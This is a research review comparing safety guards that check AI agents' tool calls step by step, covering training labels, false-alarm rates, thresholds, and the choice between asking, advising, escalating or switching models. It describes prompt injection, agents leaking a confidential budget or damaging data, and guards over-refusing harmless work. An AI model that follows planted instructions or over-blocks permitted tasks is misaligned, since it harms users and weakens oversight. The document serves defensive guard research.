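*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to it. Each operation looks routine, but together they expose a confidential document. Suppose the file is a budget and an employee has asked the agent to prepare papers for a team meeting. Anyone who sees the public link in the finished record can easily label the run unsafe. In a second run, the agent finds and moves the same file but shares it only with the team. The two runs are identical until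 the agent proposes a link, so a guard can't tell them apart before then and should allow the first two actions in both.

A label for a finished run records whether the agent did anything wrong, while a step-level guard must decide whether a proposed action should go ahead. A guard trained on finished runs may have learned that records containing planted instructions, sensitive files or powerful tools are often unsafe. If it reacts to those signs, it will also flag a sensible action proposed by an agent that read planted instructions on a web page and ignored them.

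### The same guards on runs and on steps

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on both jobs. Three benchmarks contain finished runs. In the other two, from a collection called TS-Bench, the model judges one proposed tool call, given the history before it. TS-Bench-Dojo focuses on prompt injection, which is text planted in a tool's output to redirect the agent. TS-Bench-Harm is built from openly malicious tasks. The table gives F1 scores multiplied by 100, with "unsafe" as the positive class.

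| Model | ATBench (runs) | R-Judge (runs) | ASSE Security (runs) | Average, runs | TS-Bench-Dojo (steps) | TS-Bench-Harm (steps) | Average, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 69.8 | 92.4 | 90.9 | 84.4 | 90.3 | 76.4 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 64.0 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 77.5 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8 | 66.8 | 63.9 | 53.2 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.3 | 72.9 | 84.8 | 63.3 | 72.6 | 65.9 | 69.2 |
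| Qwen3Guard-8B | 7.3 | 15.7 | 34.2 | 19.1 | 0.0 | 77.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.4 | 10.5 | 20.3 | 15.7 | 26.1 | 82.3 | 54.2 |
| ProGuard | 21.2 | 51.6 | 26.6 | 33.1 | 9.6 | 82.4 | 46.0 |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 68.8 | 90.0 | 74.5 | 77.8 | 55.6 | 66.6 | 61.1 |
| ShieldAgent | 69.8 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 79.4 | 61.2 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| Safiron | 65.0 | 45.6 | 38.7 | 49.8 | 56.5 | 34.2 | 45.4 |
| TS-Guard | 21.8 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 58.4 | 83.5 | 76.4 | 79.9 |
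| StepGuard | 71.2 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 75.2 | 84.1 |

AgentDoG's developers fine-tuned it to diagnose what went wrong in a finished run. The version here started from Qwen3-4B and scores higher than that base model on finished runs (77.8 vs. 63.3) but lower on single steps (61.1 vs. 69.2). Its single-step accuracy is 52.5%, compared with 79.3% for the base model. TS-Guard, which its developers trained to judge individual tool calls, scores higher on steps (79.9) than on runs (58.4). Safiron does poorly on both. It checks a third kind of input, an agent's complete plan before execution.

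Guards for ordinary chat do well on TS-Bench-Harm, where the request itself is often malicious, but they detect very little on TS-Bench-Dojo, where the user's request is innocent and the danger comes from what the agent does next.

AgentDoG's errors on individual steps are mostly false alarms. Zheng and colleagues found that it recognised 98.8% of unsafe actions but only 26.5% of safe ones. Its F1 of 66.6 on TS-Bench-Harm is about what a guard would get by flagging every action in a test where half are unsafe. These results would be expected if AgentDoG reacts to suspicious material anywhere in the record.

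### Other explanations for the gap

The prompts may explain part of AgentDoG's drop. Zheng and colleagues gave StepGuard and the general models a shared step prompt that told them to judge the action under review, but kept the official prompts and output formats for the specialised guards, including AgentDoG. AgentDoG may therefore have been classifying the whole record, and a better prompt might recover some of its accuracy without retraining.

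Output format can badly distort such comparisons. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer guard, AgentDoG 1.5, on four sets of finished runs, each half safe and half unsafe. The guard's accuracy was between 10.5% and 21%, while always answering "safe" would have scored 50%. Yet its precision, averaged over the two classes, was between 72% and 80%. That combination is hard to explain unless most of its answers could not be read as verdicts.

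The base model's score also seems to depend on the set-up. Qwen3-4B scores higher than AgentDoG on single steps in the main comparison, but in the analysis by class its F1 is 35.8 and AgentDoG's is 58.6. The evidence that AgentDoG flags too many safe actions is therefore stronger than the evidence that its base model is the better step-level guard.

Some guards are tested on benchmarks that their own developers helped build. TS-Bench comes from TS-Guard's developers, and the teams behind ATBench and AgentDoG overlap. Without ATBench, AgentDoG's lead over its base model on finished runs shrinks from 14.5 points to 3.4, and on ASSE Security the base model is ahead. StepGuard has a similar advantage, because some of its developers also worked on ATBench and AgentDoG, and its training data follow ATBench's risk categories. A guard will tend to score higher on a benchmark that uses the same definition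 of harm, just as content filters do best on benchmarks that match their own policies.

A second team, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), found the same tendency to over-flag. In *StepSafe*, they ran each guard step by step through recorded runs from five benchmarks. AgentDoG flagged at least one step in 58.7% of the safe runs, compared with 24.2% for TS-Guard and 21.5% for StepGuard. But they also used AgentDoG's template for finished runs, so this result doesn't rule out the prompt as a cause.

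It is still unknown how much of AgentDoG's deficit comes from its labels. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one model on the same runs, one with whole-run labels and the other with step labels, then test both on single steps with the same prompt. In its closest ablation, *StepGuard* adds labelled prefixes (unfinished runs) to the training data, but it reports the effect on finished runs, where average F1 rose from 82.0 to 83.4. Training on labels for unfinished runs evidently doesn't make a guard worse at judging finished ones.

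### Matched runs and balanced errors

StepGuard's training data contain pairs much like the two budget runs. A data generator called StepGen picks a type of risk and a set of tools. A language model plans a task in which exactly one action is the first unsafe one, and a simulator runs the plan. StepGen then returns to the point before that action and writes two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses the action and one in which it identifies the risk and finishes the task safely, for example by sharing the budget only with the team. A separate harmless run uses the same tools, so that the guard can't treat the link-sharing tool itself as the sign of danger.

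Finding and moving the file come before the split, so those actions are identical in the unsafe run and its safe counterparts. StepGen labels each action, and the guard can only tell the branches apart by judging the action where they diverge. The danger must also be visible at that point. For instance, if a tool's output contains a planted instruction, the simulator puts that instruction where the agent and guard can read it before the unsafe action. In one large batch about injection, automatic checks for format, realism and the position of the unsafe action discarded 69% of the groups.

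Adding the harmless runs with the same tools raised F1 on TS-Bench-Harm from 69.2 to 75.2, but 134 of the finished guard's 307 false alarms across the five benchmarks were still harmless uses of sensitive tools.

After a first round of training on examples, StepGuard flagged too much. It was right on 91.1% of unsafe examples and 69.3% of safe ones. The next stage used reinforcement learning, in which the guard writes several answers to each example and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer earns half a point for the correct verdict and another half for also naming the correct source of risk. Zheng and colleagues then increased the weight of whichever class had the lower accuracy. With Δ as accuracy on safe examples minus accuracy on unsafe ones, and a target gap of zero, the weights are

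weight on safe examples = 1 + 2 × max(−Δ, 0)

weight on unsafe examples = 1 + 2 × max(Δ, 0)

If the guard is right on 70% of safe examples and 90% of unsafe ones, Δ is −0.2. Safe examples then get a weight of 1.4 and unsafe ones keep a weight of 1. (The method ignores very small gaps and caps the weights. A separate factor corrects for unequal numbers of examples.)

Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, balancing raised accuracy on safe examples from 75.3% to 78.4% and lowered it on unsafe ones from 88.3% to 86.4%. The effect was larger on working agents in the AgentDojo benchmark, where the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the attack success rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points.

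Equal accuracy on the two classes is a convenient training goal, but the balancing formula doesn't account for the base rate or how bad each kind of mistake is, so it may not give the trade-off an operator needs.

### Explanations that outweigh the verdict

Many agent guards write an explanation before their verdict. Ordinary training weights every token equally, so in an answer with 288 tokens of explanation and 12 of verdict, the verdict gets 4% of the weight. A 300-token answer also counts three times as much as a 100-token answer, although each contains only one verdict.

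HazardAuditor changes this in its second stage of training. An answer earns +1 for a correct verdict, −1 for a wrong one, and a separate penalty if its format is invalid. The average reward in the batch is subtracted, and the result determines whether training makes the answer's tokens more or less likely. The loss for one answer is

L = (mean loss over explanation tokens) + 2 × (mean loss over verdict tokens)

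The training code treats the last 12 tokens as the verdict and gives them two thirds of the weight, however long the explanation is. Doubling the explanation's length no longer increases the answer's share of the batch.

Feng and colleagues tested the guard on 200 finished runs from each of four computer-using agents. The second stage raised accuracy on all four, by 13.5 percentage points for OpenClaw (from 74.0% to 87.5%), about 12 each for Claude Code and Hermes, and 4.5 for Codex. These gains can't be attributed to the new weighting alone, because the second stage also introduced the reward for correct verdicts. On R-Judge, the guard did slightly better before the second stage.

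None of this closes the timing gap. The loss concentrates training on the verdict, but in these tests the verdict still applies to a finished run. Truncation could even introduce the gap into training, because the training code cuts the end of any record longer than 16,000 tokens. If the agent creates the public link in the part that is cut, the training example shows only the agent finding and moving the budget, but is still labeled "unsafe".

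### Labels for the approach to harm

DreamGuard is meant to react before the harmful action. It is a small recurrent network that keeps a summary of the run so far, predicts the state that would follow the proposed action, and scores that predicted state. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on average, against roughly 600 for StepGuard in its own tests.

The labels start from the first hazard step, the earliest action that would cause concrete harm if the agent carried it out. For three of the four benchmarks, a language model suggested this step and two people independently reviewed it. They agreed on the exact step in 79.6% to 88.1% of cases, and a further review settled the rest. The fourth benchmark, SafetyDrift, already had step labels.

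One score predicts whether the proposed action is itself hazardous. A second, the prefix-risk score, also learns from the steps leading up to the hazard. If the hazard is d steps away, the label is

prefix-risk label = exp(−(d − 1) / 1.5), for d = 1, 2 or 3

Steps further back get 0 and the hazard itself gets 1. The label is 1 one step before the hazard, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before.

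In the budget example, creating the public link is the hazard. Moving the file, one step earlier, gets a label of 1, the same as the hazard. Finding the file gets 0.51. In the run where the agent shares the budget only with the team, finding and moving the file both get 0.

| Action in the harmful run | Whole-run label | StepGuard | DreamGuard, hazard | DreamGuard, prefix risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
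| Find the budget | unsafe | safe | 0 | 0.51 |
| Move it to the workspace | unsafe | safe | 0 | 1 |
| Create a public link | unsafe | unsafe | 1 | 1 |

The guard combines the hazard score with two running averages of the prefix-risk score, so persistent weak evidence can trigger an intervention. On ASSE Security, removing the hazard score lowered recall from 77.2% to 37.5%. Removing the prefix-risk score instead raised recall to 83.4%, but also raised the share of safe runs flagged from 9.8% to 24.9%. The hazard label therefore seems to account for most of the detection, while the softer prefix-risk label helps limit false alarms.

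StepSafe uses three landmarks in each unsafe run. The first is the step at which the risk becomes visible, the second is the violation, and the third is the last step at which stopping would still prevent the harm. More than one of them can fall on the same step. At each step the guard can let the action continue, ask for clarification, or stop it. These are the rewards:

| Position in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
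|---|---|---|---|
| Safe run, or risk not yet visible | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, no violation yet | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Violation, with harm preventable at a later step | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the violation and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If a public link exposes the budget as soon as it exists, creating the link is both the violation and the last step the guard can prevent, and the guard earns a reward only by stopping it. If the agent must also email the link to outsiders to expose the budget, the guard can still block the email.

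In training, Gu and colleagues compare each answer only with other answers to the same prefix, so a correct "continue" when the agent finds the file isn't penalised even if the guard later misses the link. They also give steps that need intervention the same total weight as steps that don't, since routine steps would otherwise dominate.

The new reward and comparison slightly improved Youden's J, which is recall minus the false positive rate, multiplied here by 100. From the same starting model, training with one reward for the whole run gave a J of 39.6, and StepSafe's method gave 41.2. The share of unsafe runs the guard failed to stop in time fell from 31.5% to 26.4%, but the share of safe runs it left alone also fell, from 73.4% to 70.1%. The finished 4-billion-parameter guard, which had further training on examples and explanations, reached a J of 53.0, compared with 46.2 for StepGuard.

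### Hindsight in the labels

A language model chose StepSafe's landmarks after reading the whole run, so its input included the public link when it labelled whether moving the budget had already revealed a risk. The definition of the first landmark requires the risk to be observable from the prefix, but the labelling instructions describe it as the earliest action showing specific intent or preparation "for the later unsafe crossing". A labeller who follows that wording has to look ahead, because moving the file looks like preparation for a leak only to someone who knows that a leak followed.

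If that happens, training rewards the guard for forecasting. Suppose a share q of training runs with the same first two actions end in a public link, and the labeller marks the move as a visible risk in exactly those runs. The average reward is 1 − 2q for continuing and 2q − 1 for asking, so asking is better once q exceeds 0.5. Equal class weights can lower this threshold considerably. If a fifth of all steps need intervention, each of those steps counts about four times as much as a safe step, and asking becomes better once q exceeds 0.2. The guard would then interrupt the employee because of the mix of runs in its training data, although this move is no more suspicious than any other.

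Forecasts can still be useful if the guard is likely to miss the harmful action later. Let r be the chance that it catches the public link when the agent proposes it. Stopping at the move prevents additional harm only in the runs where the guard would have missed the link. With C_FP as the cost of a needless interruption and C_FN as the cost of a leak, stopping early is worthwhile when

q ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + (1 − r) × C_FN)

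If a leak is 99 times as bad as an interruption and there is no later check, the guard should interrupt once the probability of a leak exceeds 0.01. If a later check catches 90% of public links, that threshold rises to about 0.09. If the later check is perfect, waiting does no harm, so there is no reason to stop early. Neither DreamGuard's decaying label nor StepSafe's reward accounts for how often a later check would catch the leak, so both can train a guard to intervene early when waiting would be better.

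Gu and colleagues took several precautions against hindsight. A second model checks each proposed label against the prefix alone, without seeing the run's original label or the first model's reasoning. It can accept, revise or reject the label, and automatic checks remove references to future events. These steps should catch labels that openly depend on the ending. But the second model still sees the proposed label, and a suggestion that the guard should ask about the move may prompt it to find a reason to ask. Having the second model label the prefix from scratch would be a stricter test.

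Their matched runs are a stronger protection. The researchers generated 512 unsafe runs, each with a harmless twin that is identical up to the violation, and labeled every shared step "continue", so how a run ends can't make the guard treat the same step differently. These pairs account for 1,024 of the 3,184 runs used in reinforcement learning, so most of the training runs lack this protection.

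The timing results can't settle the matter, because the same procedure supplied the harm steps for the test. The researchers found a correlation of 0.982 between scores based on those steps and scores based on the benchmarks' original labels. If the harm steps were much too early, many correct interventions would have counted as late and the two scores would have diverged. But the comparison is a weak test of whether the labeller marked the first sign of risk too early, because an early flag on an unsafe run counts as a success under both scores.

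The two teams also disagree about when a guard should intervene. On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first hazard in 96.3% of unsafe runs, by an average of 3.63 steps. Lin and colleagues count this as a strength. But the prefix-risk label is 0 more than three steps before the hazard, so some of those interventions must have come at steps where the guard's own training label was 0. Gu and colleagues treat an intervention two or more steps before the last preventable step as premature. By that standard, the 4-billion-parameter StepSafe was timely in 59.1% of unsafe runs, premature in 19.5% and too late or silent in 21.3%.

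Hiding the ending from labellers keeps hindsight out of the labels. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) had people label 324 proposed computer actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, using only what the guard would see (the user's instruction, the current screen and the proposed action). This hides later steps, but also most of the earlier ones. If the screen no longer shows where the budget came from, neither the annotator nor the guard can tell that sharing it is a leak. For a risk that builds up over several steps, the labeller needs to see everything up to the proposed action and nothing after it. Developers could relabel a sample of StepSafe's steps this way and count how many labels change.

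### False alarms over a long run

False alarms add up over an agent's steps just as they do over a streaming filter's tokens. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of safe steps, independently each time, would interrupt about 39% of harmless 50-step runs (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39). Reducing that to 5% would require a false positive rate of about 0.1% per step. Even at the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for its Claude Code guard, about 18% of harmless 50-command sessions would have at least one false alarm.

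Here too, real errors tend to cluster. If a guard tends to flag a certain tool, it may flag the same harmless run many times and leave others alone. With a 1% error rate per step, false alarms could interrupt anywhere from 1% of 50-step runs, if they all fall in the same few runs, to 50%, if no run has more than one. If AgentDoG's errors were independent, its 26.5% pass rate on safe steps would let only about 0.5% of harmless four-step runs finish without a flag. In StepSafe's replay, it left 41.3% of safe runs alone. The benchmarks differ, but clustered errors probably explain part of the gap.

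Checking every step helps catch harmful runs only if several steps reveal the danger. If a guard has a 50% chance of catching each of three warning signs, independently of the others, it will catch at least one in 87.5% of runs with all three. In the budget example, only one step reveals the danger, so checking the earlier steps adds false alarms but no real detections.

DreamGuard sets its threshold for whole runs instead of single steps. It records the highest score in each of a set of safe runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those scores exceeds it. If a safe run has scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, only the 0.7 counts. This accounts for the length of the runs and the clustering of errors, without assuming that errors at different steps are independent.

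The method works only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On SafetyDrift, where Lin and colleagues set the threshold, the guard flagged 3.7% of safe test runs. With the same threshold, it flagged 9.8% on ASSE Security, 13.6% on Agent Security Bench and 29.4% on AgentDojo. The SafetyDrift percentages are consistent with a test set of only 27 safe runs, in which 3.7% would be one false alarm. An operator whose agents run for longer than those in the calibration set would need to reset the threshold.

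### Results with agents running

Replayed recordings can't show what an agent does after a guard blocks it, so Zheng and colleagues put several guards in front of a working agent built on the model Qwen3.6-35B. When a guard blocked a call, the call did not run and the agent received a message to reconsider. The benchmarks AgentDojo and AgentDyn test whether planted instructions can redirect the agent. AgentHarm tests it on malicious tasks and, separately, on harmless ones. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

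| Guard | AgentDojo: attacks succeeding | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeding | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentHarm: harmful score | AgentHarm: harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 89.7 | 21.2 | 73.3 | 22.8 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.3 | 93.0 | 15.7 | 70.0 | 14.0 | 67.3 |
| ShieldAgent | 18.1 | 85.3 | 20.0 | 70.0 | 1.3 | 18.7 |
| TS-Guard | 6.2 | 92.8 | 13.8 | 70.0 | 5.4 | 58.4 |
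| StepGuard | 1.2 | 90.7 | 9.3 | 66.7 | 3.4 | 52.8 |

Averaged over AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced successful attacks by 77.3% and task completion by 2.8 percentage points. On AgentHarm, completion of harmless tasks fell much further, from 70.9% to 52.8%. The comparison did not include AgentDoG, so it doesn't show how much AgentDoG's false alarms would reduce a working agent's task completion.

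ShieldAgent's results show that high recall on recorded actions doesn't guarantee that a guard will stop the attacks an agent encounters in use. In the analysis by class, ShieldAgent recognised 96.4% of unsafe recorded actions, but on AgentDojo it reduced the attack success rate only from 25.1% to 18.1%.

The small loss of completed tasks on AgentDojo has at least two likely causes. First, a false alarm there doesn't end the run, because the agent can try something else. If a guard blocks the public link, the agent may share the budget with the team instead, and the employee still gets the papers. Second, the runs are short. StepGuard checked 4.22 calls per task on average, and at a 1% false positive rate, four checks produce a false alarm in only about 4% of harmless runs. An operator therefore can't tell from these results what would happen in runs of 50 steps.

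Lin and colleagues tested DreamGuard with a GPT-5.1 agent and simulated tools on 100 cases, 48 unsafe and 52 harmless. Without a guard, 18.75% of the unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed 94.23% of the harmless ones. With DreamGuard, 72.92% of the unsafe cases ended safely and the agent completed 90.38% of the harmless ones. With TS-Guard, the agent completed the same share of harmless cases and 66.67% of the unsafe ones ended safely, three fewer cases than with DreamGuard. With AgentDoG 1.5, the agent also completed 90.38% of the harmless cases, but only 31.25% of the unsafe ones ended safely, which suggests that guards trained on finished runs don't always flag too much. DreamGuard's threshold for this test allowed false alarms in up to 60% of safe calibration runs. The agent still completed over 90% of its harmless tasks, so either the calibration runs were a poor guide to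 these cases or most false alarms did not stop the agent from finishing.

The smallest gain comes from the test with the most ordinary tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took computer tasks that their agent could already complete and changed the environment so that a careless shortcut would do damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear YouTube entries from the browser history, which also contains entries the agent should keep. Their best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, was right on 79.9% of the individual actions in the benchmark, but on only half of those from these altered tasks.

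Without the guard, the agent completed 62.2% of the 45 altered tasks safely and did some damage in the other 37.8%. With the guard, it did damage in 33.3% and still completed 62.2% safely. The guard turned one harmful run into a safe one and halted another harmful run, but it also halted a run that would have succeeded.

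## Two labels, several possible responses

*Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes two users who give an agent the same task, which includes creating a public link to a document for a new customer. For both users, the agent proposes a link with no password and no expiry date. One user has a standing rule that links to this document need both, and that the agent must ask before creating one without them. The other has already approved links without a password, because outsiders are allowed to read the document. The agent should ask the first user and go ahead for the second.

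A guard with only the labels "safe" and "unsafe" can't represent that difference. If it labels the link unsafe and blocks it, the first user can't approve it. Besides asking the user, a system can advise the main model, send the case to a second classifier, or let a weaker model answer. These responses have different drawbacks, so the same probability of harm can justify one but not another.

### How asking changes the threshold

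Let p be the probability that the user would object to an action. As before, C_FN is the cost of letting a bad action through and C_FP the cost of blocking a good one. Let c be the cost of asking the user a question, and suppose for now that the user always answers correctly.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Go ahead | p × C_FN |
| Ask | c |
| Block | (1 − p) × C_FP |

Asking is the cheapest response when

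c / C_FN ≤ p ≤ 1 − c / C_FP

Suppose we assign a loss of 100 to an unwanted public link, 10 to a wrongly blocked one, and 1 to a question. If p is the probability that the link is unwanted, the guard should go ahead when p is below 0.01, block when it is above 0.9, and ask in between. If the guard could not ask, it would block whenever p is above about 0.09, according to the usual threshold formula.

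Users who are asked many questions may tire and miss unwanted actions. If a user catches only a share r of them, the expected loss from asking is c + p × (1 − r) × C_FN. With r at 0.5, asking is the best response only when p is between 0.02 and 0.15. Above that, the guard should block, because the user is too likely to approve something harmful.

### Safety Sentry's three decisions

Safety Sentry is a 4-billion-parameter guard that chooses between "execute", "ask" and "refuse" for each action an agent proposes. StepSafe can also ask, but its reward mainly concerns when to ask during a run. Chen and colleagues' rules for Safety Sentry describe fourteen patterns. "Execute" covers reading files and making small, contained changes. "Ask" covers actions that leave something important unresolved, such as a payment with no amount or a second-hand approval. "Refuse" covers actions that no user can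 authorise, such as cancelling an invoice to hide it from a financial report. A user might happily approve that cancellation, so refusal doesn't depend only on how likely the user is to object.

The dataset contains 9,203 labelled steps. About half come from agents working in real office software that the researchers ran, and the rest come from five existing benchmarks. Two language models labelled each step under the rules, using only the record up to the proposed action. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set.

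Some steps include a short user profile. A cautious profile requires confirmation for certain actions, and a permissive one includes advance approval for routine work. An adversarial profile includes supposed approval for something forbidden, but the correct answer is still "refuse".

The guard gives each decision a probability: p_E for "execute", p_A for "ask" and p_R for "refuse". It refuses if p_R is at least as high as both of the others. Otherwise it computes

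q = p_E / (p_E + p_A)

and goes ahead if q is at least τ, a threshold that the operator chooses. If q is lower, it asks. For the public link, q was about 0.01 with the cautious profile and 0.98 with the permissive one. Raising τ produces more questions and leaves refusals unchanged, so operators can adjust the guard without retraining it.

One weakness of the rule is that q leaves out p_R. Suppose the guard gives "execute" 0.50, "ask" 0.05 and "refuse" 0.45. Then q is 0.91, and at the threshold of 0.68 used for the main results, the action goes ahead despite a 45% chance that it should be refused. An operator could set a limit on p_R above which the guard never acts without asking.

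Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.68 because that value minimised the sum of two error rates, one for needless questions and one for missed ones. The same method gave 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system, which they interpret as riskier services needing more caution. But the sum treats both mistakes as equally bad in every service. For a well-calibrated guard, it is lowest when τ is roughly the share of "execute" steps among those that don't call for refusal, however much damage a mistake would do. An operator who wants more caution with passwords has to give missed questions more weight in the calculation.

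### How often models ask when they should

The table gives percentages for the 1,436 test steps. "Needless questions" is the share of "execute" steps on which the model produced a question, and "missed questions" is the share of "ask" steps on which it went ahead without one.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 on "ask" | Needless questions | Missed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.9 | 24.5 | 6.7 | 80.1 |
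| Ministral 3B | 51.7 | 21.2 | 13.9 | 56.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.0 | 26.5 | 16.1 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 52.0 | 36.0 | 23.0 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 60.7 | 8.7 | 29.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.7 | 62.2 | 13.5 | 14.8 |
| Safety Sentry | 91.0 | 89.2 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The first three models have an F1 of only 21% to 26% on "ask", mainly because they go ahead in most cases where they should ask a question. The strongest general models are about 70% to 73% accurate. Training made Safety Sentry 39 points more accurate than Qwen3.5-4B, the model it started from.

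That 91% measures agreement with rules written by Chen and colleagues, who also oversaw the labelling of both the training and test steps. The general models had only a short summary of the rules in their prompt, while the models that labelled the data had the detailed criteria. On an email service kept out of training, Safety Sentry scored 85.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 80.8%. Safety Sentry's lead shrank from 18 points to 4.5, or nine of the 198 steps, so much of the original lead probably came from familiarity with the training services.

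The evidence that Safety Sentry uses the profiles is stronger. The researchers built pairs of cases that differ only in whether a profile is included, which changes the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 72.5% of the cases without a profile and 56.5% of those with one. Safety Sentry scored 88.4% and 87.0%, respectively. When the researchers retrained it without the 1,535 training steps that had profiles, its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 74.3% on test steps with profiles, but by less than two points on those without. A deployed guard would also have to handle outdated preferences. In a separate set of 100 cases, contradictory or outdated profiles lowered accuracy from 87% to 81%.

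These tests all replay recorded actions, so no user answers the guard's questions. They measure how closely the guard follows the rules on when to ask, but not whether its questions would prevent harm.

### Giving the main model advice

Asking the user works when the user's wishes settle the matter, but not when someone wants a chatbot's help with a crime, because that person will probably say yes. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) proposes advising the main model instead. Its guard, GuardAdvisor, labels a prompt "harmful" or "harmless" and writes a short explanation. If it finds no concern, the prompt goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the main model receives the prompt with the explanation and responds under its own rules.

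The explanation can also help with harmless prompts. If a user asks for a live weather forecast and the main model has no access to one, GuardAdvisor can warn it not to present old or invented data as current.

Huang and colleagues conclude that this method substantially reduces needless refusals, but their most direct evidence is how accurately the guard labels prompts. GuardAdvisor correctly labelled 95.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 57.1% for Llama Guard 3 and 92.1% for IBM's Granite Guardian. If every flag led to a refusal, the three would refuse about 5%, 43% and 8% of harmless prompts. This advantage comes from better labelling, so an operator would also get it by using GuardAdvisor as an ordinary filter. GuardAdvisor recognised 86.0% of harmful prompts, fewer than the 96.1% that Llama Guard 3 recognised.

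The paper doesn't report how often the main model refuses after receiving advice. In one example, a hard filter refuses a factual question about human reproduction and the advised model answers it, but the main model also answered it without a guard. In a larger test, a language model compared GPT-4o-mini's responses with and without advice, and chose the advised response for 68.8% of the prompts that tested honesty and 63.1% of those with typos or other noise. These prompts were harmless, so the result is good evidence that advice can improve answers, but not that it prevents refusals.

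Whether advice is better than a block depends on how the main model uses it. Let π be the precision of the guard's flags. Let s be the share of wrongly flagged prompts that the main model still refuses, and β the share of correctly flagged prompts that it answers harmfully anyway. Advice has the lower expected cost when

(1 − π) × (1 − s) × C_FP > π × β × C_FN

Suppose a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, s is 0.2 and β is 0.05. At 2% precision, where nearly all flags are wrong, the left side is 0.78 and the right side is 0.10, so advice is better. At 50% precision, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is 2.5, so the system should block.

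Huang and colleagues prove that replacing a block with advice adds at most β to the risk. They argue that β is very small in practice, but they don't measure it. They show that β is zero if the system forces the main model to begin with a refusal, but forcing a refusal turns the advice back into a hard block. β may be highest for jailbreaks, since a prompt that gets past the main model's safety training may also lead it to disregard the advice.

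### Sending flagged cases to a second classifier

In Cunningham and colleagues' production system, a probe scores every exchange and flags those above a threshold for a second check by a larger classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and only the combined score can stop a response.

The researchers ran the system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. If the probe's flags had stopped responses directly, the system would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges.

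A false alarm at the first stage uses some computation and may cause a short delay. If a needless refusal has a loss of 1, a miss 99 and a second check 0.01, and the second check is reliable, then escalating is worthwhile once p exceeds 0.01/99, or about 0.0001. This is equivalent to asking a user who always answers correctly. The threshold for refusing outright is 0.01. The first stage needs a low threshold because the second never receives what the first lets through. For an earlier version, the researchers set the first threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of their own attack examples.

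Escalation also makes other labels useful. Cunningham and colleagues contrast their probe with the first stage of OpenAI's system for biology, which detects only whether a text is about biology. Refusing every text it flags would block every student with a biology question, but topic can be a good label for deciding which texts need a second check.

The cascade's main gain was a fortyfold reduction in computation. It did not lower the refusal rate. The final system refused 0.05% of production traffic, slightly more than the 0.038% refused by a single large classifier that read every exchange. The final system appeared harder to attack, but that comparison is based on one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, against two in 226,000 for the single classifier.

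### Handing over to a weaker model

When Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026, it sent flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users about the switch. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin, the range of probably harmless requests that the classifiers flag on purpose, was larger than in any earlier launch. At first the classifiers blocked almost all biology queries, and Anthropic expected many false positives. Its updated biology safeguards send flagged requests to the newer Opus 5 instead.

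The relaunch included a new classifier for a bypass that Amazon researchers had found. It stopped that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish a false positive rate in either announcement. Its launch figure of under 5% of sessions includes both correct and mistaken switches, as does the 85% drop in biology fallbacks it reported in August.

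Users can also trigger a model switch without typing anything suspicious. On Opus 5, the classifiers check files, search results and stored memory as well as the user's message, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Some classifiers block the request instead of switching models.

The cost of a mistaken switch depends on the difference between the two models. Let V be the value of a model's answer to a harmless request and D the damage from its answer to a harmful one. Switching is worthwhile when

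p × (D_strong − D_weak) ≥ (1 − p) × (V_strong − V_weak)

Both models can explain what protein is, so mistakenly switching models on that question does little harm beyond annoyance. But a biologist designing a new molecule may be using Fable 5 only because its answers are more valuable for that work.

The harm prevented by a fallback can also be close to zero. Anthropic tested the prompts in Amazon's report and found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Sending such a request to Opus 4.8 would hardly hinder an attacker, even if the classifier had labelled it correctly. The most useful label for a fallback would mark requests where the stronger model adds dangerous ability, and a label for harmful topics only approximates this.

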